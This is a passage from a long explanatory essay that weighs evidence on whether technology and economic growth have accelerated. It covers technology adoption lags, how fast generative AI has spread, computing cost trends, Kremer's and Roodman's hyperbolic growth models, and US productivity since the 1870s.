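| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Adoption lags have clearly fallen, but it is less certain that adoption has accelerated in the strict sense. Comin and Mestieri fitted a trend in which the lag shrinks by about 1.1% with each later year of invention, halving roughly every 65 years. That is exponential improvement without acceleration, and it is far slower than the halving every decade that Kurzweil claims for paradigm shifts. A constant fall of 4.3 years per decade would count as acceleration, because each cut is a larger share of the remaining lag, but it can't continue. The Internet's lag was only 6 years, so on that trend the lag would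 have reached zero for technologies invented in about 1997.

Fink and colleagues report a sharp acceleration. In their data, lags fell by 0.9% a year for technologies invented before 1990 and by 5.7% a year for those invented later. I put little weight on the second figure because it rests on three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G), which they date from commercial launch, whereas they date electric cars from a prototype. For the networks, they also count the people who live within reach of a signal rather than the people who use it.

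Recent lags also look shorter than they are because the data stop in 2023. A country that first uses a 2009 technology in 2030, for example, can't be counted. This can't explain the fall from over a century for steamships to about 50 years for electricity, since the records for both are long enough to include slow adopters.

Solar power and electric cars are useful exceptions. Both needed decades of improvement before many people wanted them.

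### Arriving sooner, but used less

A technology can arrive in a country without many people using it, so Comin and Mestieri also estimated how intensively countries used each technology after it arrived, adjusting for income. Non-Western countries averaged 47% of the Western level.

Adoption lags fell faster in poorer countries, so the gap in arrival times narrowed, but the gap in how much people used each technology widened. Non-Western countries used mechanised spindles, which date from 1779, at about 83% of the Western level, but the Internet at only 47%. Comin and Mestieri calculate that changes in adoption lags and use account for three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and non-Western countries since 1820. Lags mattered most in the nineteenth century and use in the twentieth.

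Fink and colleagues find that developing countries have caught up with rich ones in recent technologies, reaching 98% of the rich-country level for 3G and 135% for 4G. Those figures measure network coverage, which can be excellent where few people can afford much data.

### How fast has generative AI spread?

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares the spread of generative AI with that of earlier technologies, drawing on a survey of more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. It counts the years from each technology's first mass-market product, which was the IBM PC of 1981 for computers and ChatGPT for generative AI. About a quarter of workers used a computer for their job in 1984, three years after the IBM PC. A similar share used generative AI for work in 2024, two years after ChatGPT.

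In late 2024, 39% of working-age adults used generative AI at work or at home, and the later journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raises this to 45%. The Internet had reached 20% after two years, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). Bick and colleagues suggest that cost explains much of the difference. Computers were expensive and the Internet required a modem and a contract, but anyone with a phone or computer could try ChatGPT for free.

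Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that 62% of working-age adults in the same survey used generative AI by May 2026. Radio and television took more than ten years to reach half of all Americans, so generative AI has spread faster even as a share of the population. But the radio and television figures count people whose household had bought a set, while the survey counts people who used generative AI.

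Other surveys found different levels of AI use. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 49% of 5,119 US adults had ever used a chatbot, according to EMARKETER's *GenAI use reaches parity across genders as daily habits diverge*. In the same month, Edison Research found that 52% had used an AI platform in the past week, and by May the figure was 65% (PPC Land, 2026). Weekly users can't outnumber people who have ever used a chatbot, so the surveys must differ in whom they reached or what they counted as AI.

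All of these figures include people who use AI only now and then. The share falls steeply as the definition of use gets stricter.

| Measure of AI use in the United States | Share | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working-age adults who use generative AI | 62% | May 2026 |
| Workers who use it for their job | 45% | May 2026 |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 39% | Second quarter of 2026 |
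| Firms that use AI in any business function | 17–20% | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Work hours in which people use generative AI | 6.3% | Second quarter of 2026 |

The weekly figure and the share of work hours come from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Both have been rising since 2024, when they were 28% and 4.1%. The figure for firms comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, it is 37%. The overall figure for firms is lower than the figure for workers partly because most firms are small, and partly because employees often use AI that their firm has not formally adopted.

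Part of the apparent growth in AI use among US firms comes from a change in a Census Bureau survey question. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. The share that said yes rose from 4.6% in early 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank. When the bureau asked instead about AI use in any business function, the share rose to 17.3%.

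Even firms that use AI mostly use it narrowly. The Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that 57% of them use it in three or fewer business functions. Fewer than 3% of job tasks are done with AI by at least half of the workers who do them, according to Equitable Growth.

Across countries, AI resembles earlier technologies that arrived quickly but were used unevenly. Fink and colleagues report that the United States supplied more than 70% of generative AI traffic at launch but only about 25% a month later, so ChatGPT's adoption lag in many countries was close to zero. But in *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) still find large differences in adoption between the United States and Europe, and among European countries.

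### Does faster spread mean faster invention?

Faster spread brings inventions into people's lives sooner, and it may encourage invention by bringing in customers sooner. But it isn't evidence that inventors are producing more. Today's products spread quickly in large part because they are carried by older inventions, such as phones and networks.

Shrinking lags can even make invention seem faster than it is. Suppose inventors produce one major technology every ten years, while the adoption lag falls by 4.3 years per decade, as Comin and Hobijn found. A new technology would then reach a typical country every 5.7 years (10 minus 4.3), so people there would see technologies arrive 75% more often than they were invented. Once the lag stopped falling, arrivals would drop back to one every ten years, which would feel like a slowdown even though the pace of invention hadn't changed.

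## Do individual technologies improve at rising rates?

Individual technologies can be measured in natural units, such as calculations per second or bushels per acre. The strongest evidence for acceleration comes from computing.

### Computing power per dollar

Kurzweil calculated how much speed $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, with each of 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The growth rate itself therefore rose, and it kept rising through five kinds of hardware. On the curve Kurzweil fitted, that rate doubles about every 57 years.

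Other data show jumps instead of a smooth rise. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus compared the prices and speeds of 253 devices with those of arithmetic done by hand. The cost of a computation barely fell before the mid-1940s, then began to halve every year and a half. On his fitted trend, computing became about 12 times cheaper between 1910 and 1950, whereas it would have become about 10,000 times cheaper if computations per dollar had doubled every three years. Kurzweil's choice of machines may explain part of the gap, since famous machines were often ahead of their time, while Nordhaus included ordinary office adding machines.

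In *What Next?* (1999), the computer scientist Jim Gray divided the record into yet another set of periods and found doubling times of seven years for 1890–1960, 2.3 years for 1955–1985 and one year after that. All three series show that computing improved much faster in the late twentieth century than before the Second World War, but they differ on how the rate rose.

They also all stop in or before 2006. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's work to 2022, using the prices of chips instead of whole computers. It covers ordinary processors (CPUs) and graphics processors (GPUs). GPUs do many simple calculations at once, so they suit AI well. The research group Epoch AI estimates the performance per dollar of AI chips bought from 2023 to 2025.

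| Source | Hardware | Period | Years for computing per dollar to double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nordhaus | Calculators | Before 1945 | More than 100 |
| | Computers | 1945–55 | 1.5 |
| | | 1955–65 | 1.6 |
| | | 1965–75 | 1.9 |
| | | 1975–85 | 3.2 |
| | | 1985–95 | 0.9 |
| | | 1995–2006 | 1.1 |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs | 2000–05 | 1.5 |
| | | 2005–15 | 3.4 |
| | | 2015–22 | 21 |
| | GPUs | 2006–15 | 2.1 |
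| | | 2015–22 | 3.7 |
| Epoch AI | AI chips | 2023–25 | 1.7 |

Progress in computing slowed for three decades after World War II, for reasons Nordhaus could not establish, then jumped in the mid-1980s and slowed again after 2005. Until about 2004, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so chipmakers could fit more of them on a chip without overheating it. When power use stopped falling in proportion to size, clock speeds stalled. Chipmakers then put several processors on each chip, which speeds up only work that programmers can split into parallel parts.

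The 21-year figure exaggerates the slowdown. Coyle and Hampton averaged four benchmarks, and on one of them the cost of computing rose after 2015, perhaps because AI developers were competing for suitable chips. The other three give a doubling time of about 8 years. On the other hand, the slowdown seems to have begun before the mid-2010s, when Coyle and Hampton say it started. By their own estimates, the doubling time for CPUs had already more than doubled after 2005.

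Kurzweil predicted that computing per dollar would grow at a rising rate, and that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, in about 2023. By Epoch AI's estimate, $1,000 spent on AI chips in early 2023 bought about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ bit-operations per second, or one thirty-sixth of his figure. By the end of 2025 it bought about one fourteenth. The real shortfall is larger, because a useful calculation takes several bit-operations. Even if it took only one, growth at the recent rate of 49% a year would not reach his figure until about 2032. Computing per dollar is still improving very fast, but its doubling time did not keep shrinking as he predicted.

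AI software has improved faster than the chips. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with a leading language model falls 5- to 10-fold a year, halving every four to five months. This is faster than anything in the table, but the series covers only a few years, and new technologies often improve quickly at first. The price also falls only for a fixed score, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on the hardest benchmarks has come from models that cost more to run.

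### Beyond computer chips

Other kinds of information technology sped up too. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, examined six measures: storage, bandwidth and calculating speed, and the cost of each. Five of the series begin in the nineteenth century. They fitted a formula that can describe several shapes of growth:

*y*(*t*) = (1 + λ(α + β*t*))^(1/λ)

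This is ordinary exponential growth when λ is close to 0 and hyperbolic growth when λ is negative. For example, λ = −1, α = 0 and β = 1/80 give 80 / (80 − *t*), the formula from the first section. In all six cases, λ was clearly below zero.

But a single jump in the rate of improvement could produce the same result. Nagy and colleagues also tried two exponentials joined at a kink, with a faster rate after it. Allowing for the extra parameters, the kinked curve did better than the hyperbola on five of the six measures, though the differences were too small to settle the matter. The choice matters because a hyperbola implies that progress keeps accelerating, whereas the kinked curve implies that it sped up only once. The data came from a 2006 study, so they cover almost none of the slowdown in processors.

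Most other technologies show no such acceleration. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost data for 66 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels, beer and DNA sequencing. Costs clearly fell for 53 of them. The median one became about 7% cheaper each year, which halves its cost in about ten years. Transistors became 39% cheaper each year, and DNA sequencing became 57% cheaper.

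Farmer and Lafond tested whether each technology's rate of improvement stayed constant by forecasting its costs from various past dates, using only earlier data. They assumed that the logarithm of the cost would change each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. They estimated the fixed amount from five years of past changes and made more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast about as fast as they should if the underlying rates were constant. Using more years of past data made the forecasts better, which would be surprising if rates often changed. The longest forecasts tended to be slightly too optimistic, so if anything, progress slowed.

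This is good evidence against rapid acceleration, but a slow rise could go undetected. Many of the series are only 15 or 20 years long, and a growth rate that doubled every 57 years, as on Kurzweil's curve, would rise by only about a fifth in 15 years. The sample is also lopsided, since Farmer and Lafond class 39 of the 53 technologies as chemicals, and much of that data comes from a book published in 1972.

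Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, used a less direct method to cover far more technologies. They sorted 97% of US patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 fields. They found that, among 30 technologies with measured rates of improvement, those with patents more central in the citation network improved faster, and they used this relationship to estimate a rate for every field.

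Fields improved by an average of 19% a year, but over 60% of them improved by less than 12.5%. Only 201 improved faster than computer chips, which improved by 36.5% a year, and more than half of those 201 were in computing and communications. Drugs improved by about 7% a year, batteries and fuel cells by 13%, and candles by 3%. The highest estimates, of up to 229% a year, are for software. They are the least certain because hardly anyone has measured software's performance over long periods.

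Neighbouring fields can improve at very different rates, even where researchers measured those rates directly. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) lists rates from earlier work by Magee's group, including 65% a year for sending information through optical fibre and 14% for sending it electrically.

Singh and colleagues estimate only one rate per field, so their results can't show whether rates rose or fell. They rely on earlier studies, including Farmer and Lafond's, for the view that each field's rate stays roughly constant. *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems* (2011) suggests that rates may be steady because engineers tend to set targets as percentages of what they have already achieved. Keeping a rate steady can still take growing effort. For example, sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, has required more and more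 researchers.

### Fields that slowed or stalled

Aircraft speed is the classic example of a technology that stopped improving. Airliners became much faster until jets arrived in the late 1950s, and today's fly at about the same speed as those early jets. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound, but it went out of service in 2003 without a successor. The US Air Force set the current speed record for a crewed jet in 1976 with an SR-71 Blackbird.

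Flying became safer and cheaper even as top speeds leveled off. Few passengers would pay what supersonic flight cost, and satellites took over much of the Blackbird's spying. When a measure levels off, the curve alone doesn't show whether engineers have run out of ideas or customers want something else.

Farming is a better test because the product has changed little. The OECD's *Is technological progress in US agriculture slowing?* reports that US corn yields were stagnant before about 1940 and then rose rapidly. Since 1970 they have grown by 38.5 bushels per acre every 20 years, so the percentage growth rate has fallen.

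Yields don't capture every improvement, such as the money that genetically modified crops save farmers on weeding and insecticide. TFP includes such savings, but its growth in farming has slowed too. Farm TFP rose by 40–50% over 20-year periods in the late twentieth century and by only 20–30% over the most recent ones. Two teams of economists using different methods found a slowdown, although one dates it to the 1990s and the other to the 2000s. According to the OECD essay, stagnant research spending after 1980 may have been partly responsible, since farm research takes about 20 years to have its greatest effect.

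Vaclav Smil, a Canadian scholar of energy and food, argues that computer chips are a misleading model for the rest of technology. The technologies people depend on most, which supply energy, materials and food, improve far more slowly than chips. Smil calls the false expectations that chips create "Moore's curse".

Farmer and Lafond's data largely support him. Adjusted for inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890. Nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times more expensive over the decades they studied, and the costs of oil, petrol and corn show no clear decline. Flat prices can hide some progress, though, because mining companies have to mine poorer deposits and power stations have to meet stricter rules on safety and pollution.

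There is also a physical reason to expect a difference. A transistor only has to represent information, so engineers can keep shrinking it, whereas a meal has to contain a certain number of calories and a steel beam has to carry a certain load. But Smil's division between chips and everything else is too simple, because the price per watt of solar panels, an energy technology, fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

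### Adding the technologies up

Suppose each new method of computing follows an S-curve and multiplies performance by 100 over 20 years before another replaces it. Performance then grows by an average of 26% a year, however many methods follow. For growth to accelerate, later methods must bring larger gains or deliver them in less time. If each method took only 10 years to multiply performance by 100, growth would average 58% a year.

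New methods alone are not enough for acceleration, and in computing the methods have not become shorter-lived. In Nordhaus's data, vacuum-tube machines span 19 years and transistor machines span 23. Microprocessors appeared in 1971 and are still the standard 55 years later. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

Combining different technologies also requires deciding how much weight to give each one. Suppose an economy produces only computing and food, and people always want them in the same proportions. At first, the computing and the food in a standard bundle each take 50 hours of work. Every decade, the work needed for the computing halves and the work needed for the food falls by 10%. The table shows two measures of overall progress. One is growth in bundles per hour of work. The other is the simple average of the two technologies'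 performance, with each starting at 1.

| Year | Hours for computing | Hours for food | Computing's share of hours | Growth in bundles per hour over the decade | Growth in average performance over the decade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% | – | – |
| 10 | 25 | 45 | 36% | 43% | 56% |
| 20 | 12.5 | 40.5 | 24% | 32% | 68% |
| 30 | 6.3 | 36.5 | 15% | 24% | 79% |
| 40 | 3.1 | 32.8 | 9% | 19% | 87% |
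| 50 | 1.6 | 29.5 | 5% | 16% | 92% |

Both technologies improve at constant rates throughout, but the simple average accelerates because computing soon becomes much larger than food in the total. Growth in output per hour slows because computing eventually takes so little work that further improvements save hardly any. Someone looking at performance charts and someone looking at national accounts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same economy.

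The slowdown in output depends on the assumption of fixed proportions, an extreme case of what economists call weak links, tasks that production cannot do without. If people instead kept spending half their working hours on computing, and so bought much more of it as it became cheaper, total output would grow by a steady 49% per decade. If they began to replace other things with cheap computing, computing's share would rise and total growth would accelerate.

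Evidence from after 2005 looks more like the first case. Coyle and Hampton cite a 2016 study by the economist Bart van Ark, who found that investment in computing hardware had slowed even though prices were falling quickly, and that information technology was contributing less to productivity growth. They conclude that firms more often lacked the skills and organisation to use computing power well, and that a lack of computing power itself did not hold productivity back.

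## Did economic growth accelerate over the long run of history?

Total output combines different technologies into one measure by weighting each product by its price. But few records of output exist from before the nineteenth century, so economists who study longer periods rely mostly on population estimates. Until about 1800, most people lived close to subsistence, and better ways of growing food increased the population but hardly made people richer. Population growth was therefore a rough sign of improving technology.

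By this measure, growth sped up from less than 0.001% a year before farming to about 2% a year in the 1960s. Researchers disagree about whether the rise was steady or came in a few jumps, and about whether it is over.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, attributes the acceleration to a feedback loop between population and technology. Discovering an idea takes the same effort however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will have twice as many ideas, which everyone can use. The resulting improvements in technology then make it possible to feed more people.

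In the model, *A* is the level of technology, *p* is population and the amount of land is fixed. Output is

*Y* = *A* × *p*^α

where α is between 0 and 1, so that each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Like the economist Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that population rises until income per person, *Y*/*p*, has fallen back to a fixed level at which it stops growing. With income per person fixed, it follows that

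growth rate of *p* = growth rate of *A* / (1 − α)

Kremer puts 1 − α, the share of output that goes to landowners, at about a third. A 1% improvement in technology then supports roughly 3% more people. The second half of the feedback is that more people improve technology faster:

growth rate of *A* = *g* × *p*

Here *g* is research productivity per person. Putting the two equations together gives

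growth rate of *p* = *c* × *p*, where *c* = *g* / (1 − α)

The growth rate rises in proportion to the level, so growth is hyperbolic. If population starts at 1 and *c* is 1/80, the solution is 80 / (80 − *t*), the formula from the first section.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, uses a simple example to show how improving technology can make economic growth accelerate. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital and skills and produces one unit of output. It reinvests enough to double all three within a generation. If technology stays the same, output also doubles every generation, which is exponential growth at a constant rate. If the economy also doubles its technology, output quadruples. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so it triples every input, including technology, and output grows ninefold.

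### Does the model fit?

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Population growth was about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people. Population size alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, and the result was similar when he used only the data after 200 BC. Giving more weight to longer periods lowered the figure to 62%, but the relationship remained.

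Technology might instead have sped up by itself, with each invention making the next one easier and population growth being a result rather than a cause. Kremer calculates that to match the population data, technology's growth rate would then have to rise about eightfold whenever the level of technology doubled. That level roughly doubled after the Second World War, but no such rise in the growth rate followed.

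He also compared regions cut off from one another. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If all four started with similar technology and population densities, the largest region had the most inventors and should have advanced fastest.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² in about 1500 | Model's estimate |
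| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by size. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, and mainland Australia had boomerangs and spear-throwers. Tasmania had neither of these tools, and its people had even lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which is smaller still, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

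If size made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 24 chance of the four regions coming out in this order. But four regions are a small sample, and size could matter for other reasons. For example, a larger landmass probably has more wild plants and animals worth domesticating. The model also puts the population density of the Americas at less than a sixth of the estimate from historical sources. For the model to reach the Old World's density by 1500, the feedback had to be about six times as strong as the one Kremer found in the world population data. He blames part of this on poor estimates of the starting population and on treating sub-Saharan Africa as part of the Old World.

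### Infinity on 13 November 2026

Three decades before Kremer, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois had fitted a hyperbola to world population without any economic model. They used 24 estimates covering the years from the birth of Christ to 1958, and their formula was

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that this curve is almost exactly Kremer's. It becomes infinite at *t* = 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026. The three engineers gave a margin of error of five and a half years. Their date is close to the 2029 that Korotayev later obtained from milestones. Kremer presumes that they were joking about the infinite population.

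The date passed with a little over 8 billion people alive. A year earlier, the formula had called for 179 billion.

The table compares the formula with the population figures Kremer used. The figure for 2000 is a standard estimate.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's yearly growth over the next decade | Actual yearly growth over the next decade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
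| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | | |

Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that population had long been above the formula's prediction and still was in 1994. Population fell below the prediction in the second half of the 1990s, but its growth rate had diverged from the formula about twenty years earlier. The formula required the growth rate to keep rising, but by Roodman's figures it peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Falling birth rates caused the slowdown. Famine and overcrowding, the usual fears in 1960, had little to do with it.

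### A few eras or one long curve?

Population stopped being a good guide to technology once people began to get richer, so later researchers turned to gross world product, which is GDP for the whole world. The figures for early periods still come mostly from population estimates. DeLong (1998), whose series goes back to one million BC, assumed that income per person changed little for most of that time. Roodman's series starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people living on $400 a year each.

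Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, argues that long-run economic growth consists of a few eras, each with its own constant growth rate. He revised DeLong's early figures, extended them to two million BC and fitted two versions of this model. One adds four exponentials. The other, which he prefers, has three exponentials and lets the change from one to the next be sudden or gradual.

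| Era | Doubling time with three eras | Doubling time with four eras |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years, from about 4900 BC | 860 years, from about 4700 BC |
| Early industry | – | 58 years, from about 1730 |
| Industry | 6.3 years, from about 2020 | 15 years, from about 1903 |

The modeled change to farming is sudden, probably because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. In the three-era version, the change to industry is so gradual that industry becomes the larger part of the economy only in about 2020. Hanson suggests that a faster way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, which would explain why each era depended on growth in the one before.

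The three-era and four-era models both miss the data by less than 2% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But the era models also have more adjustable parameters, so they should fit better.

Growth has since been slower than the three-era version predicted. That version implies that the world economy should have doubled about every 13 years in the early twenty-first century, before the doubling time fell to 6.3 years. By Roodman's figures, the latest doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

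Hanson also used his eras to forecast growth. In the three-era version, each era grew more than a hundred times as fast as the last. If that happened again, the economy would double every one to three weeks. In his final version, it would double within days, and the change might come within a century. The forecast extrapolates from two or three past transitions, and Hanson calls the evidence weak.

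Roodman instead treats the whole period since 10,000 BC as one process. In his model, as in Kremer's, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, but random shocks such as plagues and wars also raise or lower output, and their effects carry forward. His best estimate is that the growth rate is proportional to output to the power of 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by 46%. In Kremer's simple model, each doubling of population doubles the growth rate.

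He ran the fitted model forward 10,000 times from 2019. Output became infinite in practically every run, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. The smooth version of the curve rises from $74 trillion in 2019 to $500 trillion in 2037. That would take average growth of about 11% a year, compared with less than 4% from 2000 to 2019.

Roodman also checked whether earlier data could have predicted later output. The economy of 1820 was larger than in 95% of the paths his model produced from the data up to 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high, even when the model used all the earlier data, and the four figures since 1990 were surprisingly low. If history were one process with independent shocks, the surprises should not cluster like this. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth did break with the past.

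He also does not expect output to become infinite. When he changed a related model so that growth used up natural resources, output collapsed instead of exploding. He takes the date as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could speed up or shrink dramatically.

The date at which a fitted hyperbola reaches infinity also tends to vary from one fit to another. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, the physicists Johansen and Sornette (2000) used population, output and financial indices to estimate a date of 2052, give or take ten years. Hanson's hyperbola, fitted at about the same time, reached infinity almost half a century earlier.

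### How good are the early figures?

All these fits rely on numbers that nobody recorded at the time. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas supplied most of Kremer's pre-1900 figures, jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) reports that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He found almost no evidence that growth had been speeding up steadily before the centuries around the industrial revolution. He thinks a single change from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well as steady acceleration does.

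A small error in one population estimate could change whether growth appears to have accelerated. Kremer's figures are 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years in the first period and every 1,130 years in the second, which is clear acceleration. But if there were 255 million people in the year 1, the doubling times would be about 1,670 and 2,040 years, and growth would have slowed. An error of this size is quite possible for a year when much of the world had no census.

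In the discussion that followed, Garfinkel reported fitting a model to the population data up to 1700 in which the growth rate depends on population raised to some power. A power of 0 means exponential growth, and a power of 1 is Kremer's simple model. The data were consistent with powers from about −0.2 to 0.5. If the data are reliable, this range rules out Kremer's value but not exponential growth. Roodman replied that the exact power matters little, because any value above 0 eventually leads to a singularity.

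The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too noisy to be much use. He argued that throwing them out removes some of the evidence against steady acceleration, since growth in that period had looked too slow to fit that pattern. He added that one continuous process is a simpler explanation than several eras, and that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data improve. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same. Part of the early rise may have been a one-off, because potatoes and maize from the Americas allowed Europe and Asia to feed more people.

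Garfinkel also doubts that invention drove most growth before the industrial revolution. Farmers cleared new land, acquired draught animals and adopted crops that other people had bred. If he is right, even perfect population figures would be a poor measure of the pace of invention.

The comparison over the longest periods still holds, because no plausible error in the ancient figures could bring growth before farming anywhere near the rates of the past two centuries. But the data can't show whether growth sped up between the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which would distinguish a long-standing hyperbolic trend from one or two jumps. Hanson's *Testing My Growth Model* also concedes that the data on the earliest eras are "pretty poor".

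### Two percent a year since the 1870s

The data for the United States are much better, and they show steadier growth. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, enough to make people nearly 20 times richer. This is exponential growth, with no acceleration in the strict sense. Growth has slowed since about 1970, but the slowdown is small compared with the changes in Kremer's and Hanson's data.

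US growth is a better guide to the pace of new technology than world growth, because the United States has spent most of this period at or near the technological frontier. World output also grows when poorer countries adopt existing technology, as China has done. Such growth can keep world output rising quickly for decades without faster invention, but it ends when the poorer countries have caught up.

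The steady 2% is the result of an earlier acceleration. Kremer notes that growth in income per person rose from about 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century. If the hyperbolic process had continued, growth should have kept rising.

A more general version of Kremer's model can account for both the long acceleration and the steady 2%. It uses an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1992:

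yearly increase in *A* = *g* × *p*^ψ × *A*^φ

In the simple model, ψ and φ are both 1. If φ is less than 1, each further percentage gain in technology takes more effort than the last. When population grows at a constant rate *n*, technology settles into constant growth too:

growth rate of *A* = ψ*n* / (1 − φ)

Kremer calculates that values of 6/5 for ψ and 2/5 for φ fit both periods. With population growing by 1% a year, technology grows by 1.2 × 1% / 0.6 = 2%. But if population depends on technology, as it did before 1800, the same values make population growth proportional to population again, so population follows a hyperbola. He chose the values to match these two facts, so the agreement doesn't confirm the model, but it does show that the same research process can produce either steady or hyperbolic growth, depending on whether better technology leads to more people.

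### How falling birth rates could have cut the feedback

Kremer's full model also explains why population would eventually stop keeping up with technology. Population can grow only so fast, because there is a limit to how many children people have. Once technology improves faster than that, income per person begins to rise. At low incomes, richer families have more surviving children. At high incomes they have fewer, perhaps because time spent on children costs more in lost wages and because parents pay for longer schooling. Population growth then falls while technology continues to improve, so hyperbolic population growth ends and people become richer.

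The blogger Scott Alexander (2019) concludes in *1960* that slower population growth cancelled the singularity. The economy still turned ideas into wealth, but wealth no longer led to more people who could have ideas.

World population alone doesn't quite explain the timing, because its growth rate kept rising until 1968, when American income growth had already been steady for almost a century. One reason may be that much of the twentieth-century population boom took place in countries too poor to employ many researchers. In Kremer's regional figures, Europe's population grew by about 0.8% a year in both 1800–1850 and 1950–1975, while India's growth rate rose from 0.4% to 2.2%. In the regions that did most of the research, greater wealth seems to have stopped producing faster population growth long before 1968.

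If this account is right, frontier growth stopped accelerating because the supply of researchers no longer rose with output, which could happen even without new ideas running out. The general model also implies that growth will eventually fade if population stops growing and nothing else adds to research. Anything that let people turn output into more researchers could restore the feedback from output to research. Alexander suggests that AI might do this, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the supply of AI "cognitive labour" is growing hundreds of times faster than the human supply.

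## Has productivity growth slowed since 1970, and has AI changed that?

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since the 1870s, but that figure reflects both better technology and changes in how much people work. Output per hour excludes changes in working hours, and it has grown much less steadily. Its growth was fastest in the middle of the twentieth century, slowed around 1970, sped up for about a decade from the mid-1990s and then slowed again. Growth has picked up since 2023, while generative AI has been spreading.

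### The American record

The economist Robert Gordon traced US productivity back to the nineteenth century in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). The table gives his yearly growth rates for output per hour and for total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that doesn't come from more labour and capital.

| Period | Output per hour | TFP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1870–1920 | 1.8% | 0.5% (from 1890) |
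| 1920–1970 | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| 1970–2014 | 1.6% | 0.6% |

Productivity growth rose in the early twentieth century and fell after 1970. Slower growth in total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for nearly all of the decline, because more capital and better education together added about one percentage point a year to productivity growth both before and after 1970.

The last row hides a burst of faster growth. In 1987 Robert Solow, the founder of growth accounting, remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." But output per hour in American businesses grew by 3.3% a year from 1996 to 2004, according to *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) from the San Francisco Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank. Computers were getting cheaper very quickly, firms in most industries were buying them, and big retailers were reorganising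 their deliveries around them. Growth then fell to 1.5% a year from 2005 to 2022. The slowdown began before the 2008 financial crisis, so the crisis can't have started it.

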